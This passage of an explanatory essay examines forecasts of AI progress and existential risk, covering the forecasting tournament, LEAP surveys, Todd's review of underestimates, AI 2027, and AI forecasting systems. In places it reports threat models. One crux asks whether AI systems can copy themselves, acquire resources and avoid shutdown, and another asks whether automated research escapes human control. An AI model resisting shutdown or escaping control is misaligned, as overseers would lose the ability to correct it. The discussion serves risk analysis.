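The two groups also agreed more about what AI would be able to do than about the effects it would have. The median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. For an AI that had written three New York Times bestsellers, the median dates were 2038 and 2050. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. The economists in the 2026 survey of growth forecasts also disagreed mainly about the effects of a given level of AI progress.

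According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some people may just be pessimists. Karger suggests that they may instead believe that the world is fragile in general, or that AI will make the other dangers worse. The tournament could not distinguish between these explanations.

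### How little the debate changed

| Median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio fell less, with the experts' figure going from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. All of the narrowing came from the experts lowering their figure, since the superforecasters started lower and also moved down.

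Even the experts' change may have had little to do with persuasion. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and Karger accepts that this makes changes of mind hard to measure. Some of the arguments were also poor. Karger recalls that one expert relied on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further.

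Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for confirmation, which is safer when nobody will ever check the forecast. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The overestimation does suggest bias, but the pattern of forecasts is what one would expect from anyone who thinks, rightly or wrongly, that the danger begins only when AI becomes much more capable.

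### Whether to take the numbers literally

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the experts and the superforecasters. It then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

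So the 2% meant little more than "unlikely". The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities, and for the experts, most of whom already had a view. But the institute had not tested this by the time of the 2024 interview. Without such a test, part of the difference between 3% and 0.38% could come from how people turn a vague sense of "very unlikely" into a number.

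The participants were not a random sample either. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection could also have narrowed the gap between the groups. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told Karger that they declined because they thought the risks were not real. Karger therefore warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since it could be above or below both.

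### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
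| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. A reader who had trusted both groups equally about the speed of AI progress should now give the experts' view a probability of about 79%, because the experts had considered the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had (8.6% against 2.3%). The other three results also favor the experts, but multiplying all four ratios would exaggerate the evidence because the same improvement in language models produced all four results.

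The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their errors were smaller on AI and larger on climate technology. Some of the experts' better accuracy on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress.

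Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that did not happen. (Forecasters asked about AI progress during 2025 were mostly close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.)

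### What short-run accuracy reveals about 2100

The institute had hoped to use the short-run results to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. But the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Nobody can therefore dismiss either the high or the low estimates by saying that the people who gave them forecast badly. The superforecasters' record on elections and gold prices does not make their figure of 0.38% better supported than the higher estimates.

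Skill at short-run forecasting may still help with long-run questions, despite this result. The institute compared accuracy up to 2025 with *opinions* about 2100. Testing whether the skill carries over would require measuring accuracy about 2100, which nobody can do yet. The high and low estimates also may not be equally likely to be right, since the arguments for them may differ greatly in quality, and the correlation is no evidence about that.

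The correlation could also be near zero because the questions were the wrong ones for this purpose. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. Avital Morris, in a post written with the institute, concludes that if both sides expect the same 2030, what happens in 2030 cannot show which is right about 2100. If worried people give an event 30% and unworried people give it 25%, its occurrence favours the worried side by a factor of only 1.2. Some of the questions that resolve in 2030 should be more useful for comparing experts with superforecasters, such as whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%.

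### Looking for questions that would change minds

The tournament covered many subjects, and participants discussed them mostly in written comments, so critics could blame the stalemate on shallow discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested that explanation with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

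Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and could summarise each other's arguments well by the end. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, a development unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

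(An existential catastrophe in this study meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost all power to AI would not count. It could count in Carlsmith's estimate.)

Participants also looked for cruxes, events that people could observe by 2030 and that would change someone's estimate for 2100. For each of about 40 candidates, they gave the chance that the event would happen, their estimate of catastrophe if it did, and their estimate if it did not. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates this with a concerned person at 25% who thinks some event is 20% likely. If it happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it does not, their estimate rises to 29.7%. The numbers fit together:

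0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Anyone who expects to be less worried in 2030, on average, should already be less worried today. So if two people agree about how likely an event is, they cannot expect that learning whether it happens will bring them closer together on average, assuming the more worried person would stay more worried either way. A useful crux must therefore be a question on which their predictions differ.

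The best question the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, but said such a conclusion would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if no such conclusion was reached by then. Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

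Several findings together could have a larger effect than any one of them, but the study asked about each event separately because there were too many combinations. People may also be wrong about how they would react to news. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, have since interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to produce 75 more questions of this kind.

Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes. One of the strongest cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The concerned participants would change their views if alignment researchers did, and the sceptics if superforecasters did, but the other side's peers would influence each group much less. This can be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something. But it also means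 that agreement within a group is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

### Time, slow change and trust in theory

The participants disagreed much less about some of the larger questions than their estimates for 2100 would suggest.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
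| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' estimate rises from 0.12% in the second row to 30% in the third, partly because they expect the trouble later. But the third row covers more kinds of harm as well as a longer period, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the rise. The last row is better evidence about timing. Both groups expect AI to surpass people at almost all cognitive work this century, but the sceptics think it will take centuries more to displace humans. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would continue to require humans.

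These dates reflect different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted unusually strong evidence for any claim that something would end humanity within decades. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These are rival reference classes, like the inventions and successor species that Alexander compared, and after eight weeks of discussion the two groups had not settled which was the better fit.

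The groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. Concerned participants were willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The sceptics' approach protects them from persuasive but bad arguments, but it means they would learn late about any danger that gives little warning. The concerned group could recognise such a danger earlier but is more easily misled. Which approach is better depends partly on whether weaker systems will show the problem before stronger ones can do serious harm, which the two sides also disagree about.

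The concerned participants were much more confident than the sceptics that human well-being would be high in 2100 if people deployed powerful AI and survived it. The sceptics expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad.

### Where the arguments part

People may argue differently in a study than in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for points where the two could not both be right.

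The guests mostly agreed on what AI can do today and which outcomes would be terrible, but disagreed about what causes what. Present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the basic disagreements between opponents. Causal beliefs made up 29% of the premises and 40% of the disagreements, while forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the disagreements. Values accounted for 11% of the disagreements, which was less than their share of the premises.

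One pair is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun, who expects gradual progress, argues that people will develop countermeasures as they always have, and that each person's AI assistant will block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single bug. Past countermeasures don't reassure him, since they came after mistakes that people survived. Koçak and colleagues identify seven points of conflict between the two, four of which would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

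Among all the guests, the most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Koçak and colleagues summarise this as a dispute between design and emergence, over whether AI is a product whose behaviour its makers can foresee or a process that goes beyond what they foresee.

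Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is far too small to support the idea that only pessimists rely on long chains of reasoning. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample, and they may have reasons they did not give on air. However, two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented.

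Evidence could in principle settle most of the disagreement about extinction, although the adversarial collaboration suggests that little of that evidence will arrive by 2030. In the debate about AI companions, however, guests often disagreed about what a genuine relationship is, which more data on loneliness would not settle.

### When to average and when to look for the dividing assumption

Combining forecasts helps when people make different mistakes. In the tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, because some people's overestimates cancelled others' underestimates. But combining forecasts can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares. Most participants thought a gold-level Olympiad performance by 2025 was very unlikely, so the median probability was also very low.

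For a question such as next year's price of hydrogen, a listener should usually take the median of several informed people's estimates rather than try to pick the best one. The estimates of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration are harder to combine. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, about a sixth as much. Neither result describes what either group thinks. A range, or a pair of figures for Belief and Plausibility, would at least show that the groups disagree.

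If the listener needs a single number for a decision, an ordinary average is the right kind to use, for the same reason as with the gambling machine, but the two groups don't have to count equally. Giving the concerned group a weight of 10% instead of 50% lowers the result from 10% to about 2%. The result depends almost entirely on that weight, which the tournament's accuracy results don't determine.

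When estimates fall into two clusters and months of discussion leave them there, the listener will learn more by looking for the assumption that separates them. One candidate here is how quickly AI would go from matching people at most cognitive work to displacing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% if this takes a few decades or less and at 0.2% if it takes centuries. If they think the fast version is 30% likely, the total is

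0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 6.1%

If they think it is 10% likely, the total is 2.2%. The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted average of the two groups, but the weight is now the answer to a question about AI instead of a judgment about whom to trust. Evidence can change that answer, such as evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research or how fast companies can build robots. Speed may explain only part of the gap, because the groups also disagree about how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond. Each of those disagreements can be separated out in the same way.

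## Checking AI forecasts against what has happened

Some of the assumptions that divide forecasters, especially about how fast AI will improve, can already be checked against evidence. In 2025, many people made numerical forecasts of what AI would do by 2026 or 2030, and AI has since exceeded a good share of them. Comparing these forecasts with the results can show which way forecasters tend to be wrong, and about what.

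### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Many of these numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. It asks the same people new questions every month and sometimes repeats an old one. At its launch it had about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and some 1,400 members of the public also answer. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

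For most quantities, panellists give a middle estimate and a range of plausible values. They also explain their reasons, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. In those surveys, the economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts made similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The disagreement was within each profession, so knowing a forecaster's profession helps little in predicting their forecast.

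The first report contained a mistake that matters to anyone who quotes it. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had in fact asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description when they looked back at the end of 2030. That is a forecast of a vote share. A reader of the report noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects 20% to choose it even if it does not. The right answer to the survey question is then

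0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute corrected the wording but could not correct the answers it had already collected, and at least one superforecaster admitted reading the question as asking for a probability. It is therefore unclear exactly what the 23% measures. The institute had a good reason to ask indirectly, because it can count votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Still, asking for the plain probability as well, as titotal suggested, would have avoided the confusion.

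### What the panel expected in spring 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first survey. Panellists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, whose levels represent increasingly important kinds of technology. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

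| Level of impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. Some people's answers changed much more than these averages, with 15% of participants rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one. The scale measures only the size of AI's impact, so a cure for most diseases and a disaster that killed most people could both rank near the top.

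The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined as a system that people can buy and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

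These figures put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of the 80%, or about 40%, and the chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. (This is approximate because it multiplies one group median by another.) The heading in the institute's own post drops the "if" and reports that experts expect AGI by 2050. The question is again about the panel's opinion, but this time the answer is a probability.

Superforecasters used to be the more cautious group about AI's abilities. On this question they now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do.

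### Forecasts that were too slow

Panellists also predicted METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, this time at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them.

When the survey opened, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was still below both forecasts, so it doesn't prove on its own that they were too low. But more than seven months of the year remained, and if the horizon kept doubling about every seven months, as it had since 2019, it would reach about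 six and a half hours by the end of the year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of such forecasts and found that even his own had been too slow on most measures. Todd is a LEAP panellist who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he might be expected to find that fast forecasts did well.

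| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
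| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that they scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year. Todd may turn out to have been too optimistic about revenue, since he expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

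LEAP's experts underestimated progress in programming even more. In late 2025 their median forecast for the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. One reader pointed out, however, that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one, so AI's overall ability had improved less than the rise in the best single score suggests.

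Some forecasters got the pace right. In a survey described by Epoch AI, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, though the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. The phrase "almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore a little strong.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also expected test scores to rise in equal steps, so that a score that had gone from 2% to 4% would reach 6% next. On many tests, the pattern was closer to repeated doubling, which would take the score to 8%, 16% and 32%, though doubling has to stop somewhere below 100%. He says he had corrected both mistakes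 by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

### The record of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years, with human extinction as one possible ending. So far it has been one of the more accurate forecasts in Todd's review, though many readers thought its timeline was absurdly fast. In the scenario, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point. But overall, events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, so something it placed a year after publication would take 13 to 17 months.

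The 70–90% estimate comes from the people who wrote the scenario, who have an interest in the answer and had to choose which measures to count. On its blog in early 2026, the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, while admitting that it has flaws. The scenario's most disputed events also come later than anything in this record. Accurate forecasts of revenue and programming up to 2026 give real support to the scenario's premises. But whether automated research would then escape human control is a separate prediction, and the record so far contains almost no evidence about it.

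Company leaders also predicted capabilities well. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Less evidence supports their predictions about the economy. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. No large rise had appeared by October 2026, but it could still happen, since the period runs to 2030.

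### How far off the mathematics forecasts were

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate, as Todd reports it, was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous problems in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

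A median date of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier one, so the result doesn't refute the researchers outright. How surprising it is depends on how much of that 50% they would have put on the first two years, which we can estimate roughly with the log-normal curve used earlier for arrival dates. With a median wait of 30 years and a sigma of 1.0, the chance of arrival within two years is about 0.3%. With a sigma of 1.5, it is about 4%. A researcher with a 2054 median would therefore have been badly surprised unless their spread of dates was extremely wide.

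Later forecasts were not much better. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter of them put it at 30% or below. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. If the proof holds, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by forecasting 50%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. Even in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted the breakthrough. Marcus made a strong claim too when he called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", and he was wrong.

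### What these mistakes show about catastrophe and utopia

Anyone who lowered a capability forecast in this period because predictions about technology are usually hype made it less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found underestimates in its 2022 tournament. Doubt moves an estimate towards a baseline, and people used the slower trend from before 2024, which was out of date.

The misses on mathematics, programming and revenue share a cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen independent ones. They don't show that AI forecasts are always too slow. A shortage of chips or electricity could make the next round of forecasts too fast all at once. Some experts whom Alexander consulted doubt that AI poses a special problem for forecasters. Anyone who now adjusts every forecast toward faster progress will correct twice if the forecaster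 has already made that adjustment.

Treating these results as evidence that forecasts of extinction or utopia were too low would be a worse mistake. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100 and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, so their low estimate did not depend on AI being weak. If news about capabilities raised the 90% to 100% and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would rise in proportion, to 0.13%.

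If powerful AI comes in 2035 instead of 2070, researchers will have 35 fewer years to learn how to control it. That is a reason to raise the estimated chance that control fails. How far to raise it depends on how hard control is and how much the extra years would have helped, and we can't learn either from mathematics results.

Amodei's claim about disease gains a little more credibility. In the earlier example, a listener gave a 0.6 chance that powerful AI would arrive soon enough, and the whole chain came to 6%. Raising the 0.6 to 0.9 brings the total to 9%. The rest of the doubt concerned trials, regulators and access to treatment. These are questions of adoption, on which the cautious forecasters have the better record. They correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

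Test results can also overstate how useful AI is at work. METR tests agents on self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check, and the agents do worse on messier tasks. Its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they rise. The systems that are ahead of almost every forecast in mathematics are still not dependable at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

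### Why political forecasts have done worse

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the forecasters with the best records on AI earned them on technical questions. ("Alpha" is investors' term for an edge over the market.) Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would turn into chatbots, then into models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then into agents. His estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was also close. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological camps, and AI that shifted people's political views, and these mostly didn't happen. *AI 2027* contains a similar error. It describes China bringing its AI laboratories together under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek,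 Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo's explanation is that a technical forecaster could do well by extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph and believing the result, however strange it sounded. There is no such line for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate, or how the public will react to a first serious accident. Nardo expects these questions to matter more from now on. *AI 2027* treats the political response as an input that its model does not predict. It came with two endings, even though it looked only two years ahead and a team produced it. *What 2026 Looks Like* looked five years ahead, and Kokotajlo wrote it alone during a weekend workshop.

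This is a small sample, and Kokotajlo contributed to both works, but the errors differed by subject. The technical forecasts that failed mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, while Kokotajlo's political ones failed because less happened than he feared. Correcting for these errors by making every part of a scenario more dramatic would therefore make its political forecasts less accurate.

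Forecasters have learned to extrapolate AI capabilities, but their record on politics is weaker. A claim that AI will kill everyone or cure nearly everything rests partly on political forecasts, because how AI is deployed and controlled depends on laws, rivalry between countries and what people will tolerate.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Some people are skilled at forecasting, but most of the evidence for this covers short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events mostly happened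 about as often as the forecasts implied, though with systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. The longest of those forecasts looked years ahead rather than decades.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) lists the poor fit between excellent forecasters and long-term questions among the main difficulties. Very few people have tested forecasters over decades, because very few wrote down probabilities that long ago. Philip Tetlock collected some forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues published the results in 2023. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change, even over shorter periods. Accuracy also fell faster on border questions as the time horizon lengthened.

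So long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, and whether expertise helps in the short run is some guide to whether it will help later. The AI experts' edge over superforecasters on recent progress is therefore mildly encouraging for their longer forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It doesn't support their forecasts of extinction, where they have no short-run record. Tetlock and his colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, which reach a new country perhaps once a decade. AI is likely to be harder to forecast, because a five-year forecast about it can be out of date within weeks.

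The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which both LEAP's experts and its superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. Their considered opinion deserves attention, but nobody can score the forecast yet, and such an event could fall far short of extinction.

### What AI forecasting systems can add

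AI systems now make forecasts by searching the news and data, breaking a question into smaller ones, and usually combining several answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning systems in one autumn 2025 tournament combined forecasts this way. On ordinary questions that resolve within weeks or months, AI systems are about as good as the best human forecasters.

By July 2026, several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges the main weakness, which is that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so comparing them with the systems' answers requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people's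 performance at one point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound.

Live contests avoid this problem. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved calls such wins closer to exhibition results. The most careful comparison may be *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. The new gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

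Most strong claims about AI are conditional, unlike the questions in these contests. One such claim is that if someone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters, and a new test is under way.

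A good answer to a conditional question can still mislead someone who wants to know what causes what. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious warning sign has a 20% chance of occurring, and that governments pause AI development in 80% of the cases with a warning and 10% of those without.

| | Chance of catastrophe with a pause | Chance without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Serious warning sign | 10% | 20% |
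| No serious warning sign | 1% | 2% |
| All cases together | 7.0% | 2.9% |

The pause halves the risk whether or not there was a warning. But a forecaster who correctly estimates the chance of catastrophe will say 7% if governments pause and 2.9% if they don't, because governments mostly pause when the risk is already high. To isolate the pause's effect, forecasters can compare cases that differ only in whether governments pause. Ten yes-or-no background conditions give 1,024 combinations to forecast, which no human team would attempt but an AI system could do easily. At least one company offers something similar, though nobody has shown how well it works. The institute is testing the idea on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

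Long-range questions are harder still to test. Developers often check a forecasting system by giving it only the information available at some past date and asking about later events. But text from 2025 already records how the 1990s turned out, so a language model trained on it can't be tested fairly on that decade with 25-year questions. AI forecasters have also been as slow as human forecasters to foresee progress in AI itself.

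For now, a listener can use these systems to forecast the parts of a claim that will be settled soon, such as whether a drug trial will finish on time or a law will pass. The systems can answer hundreds of such questions for little money, and their forecasts can replace guesses in a chain of premises. An AI system's estimate of the probability of extinction or utopia has no better track record than a person's.

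## Reporting the result as a probability, a range or words

A listener who has worked through a claim ends up with an estimate, usually a percentage. If they pass it on, other people may act on it without knowing how much of it is guesswork.

### The case against giving governments a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would accept the figure without seeing their evidence. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

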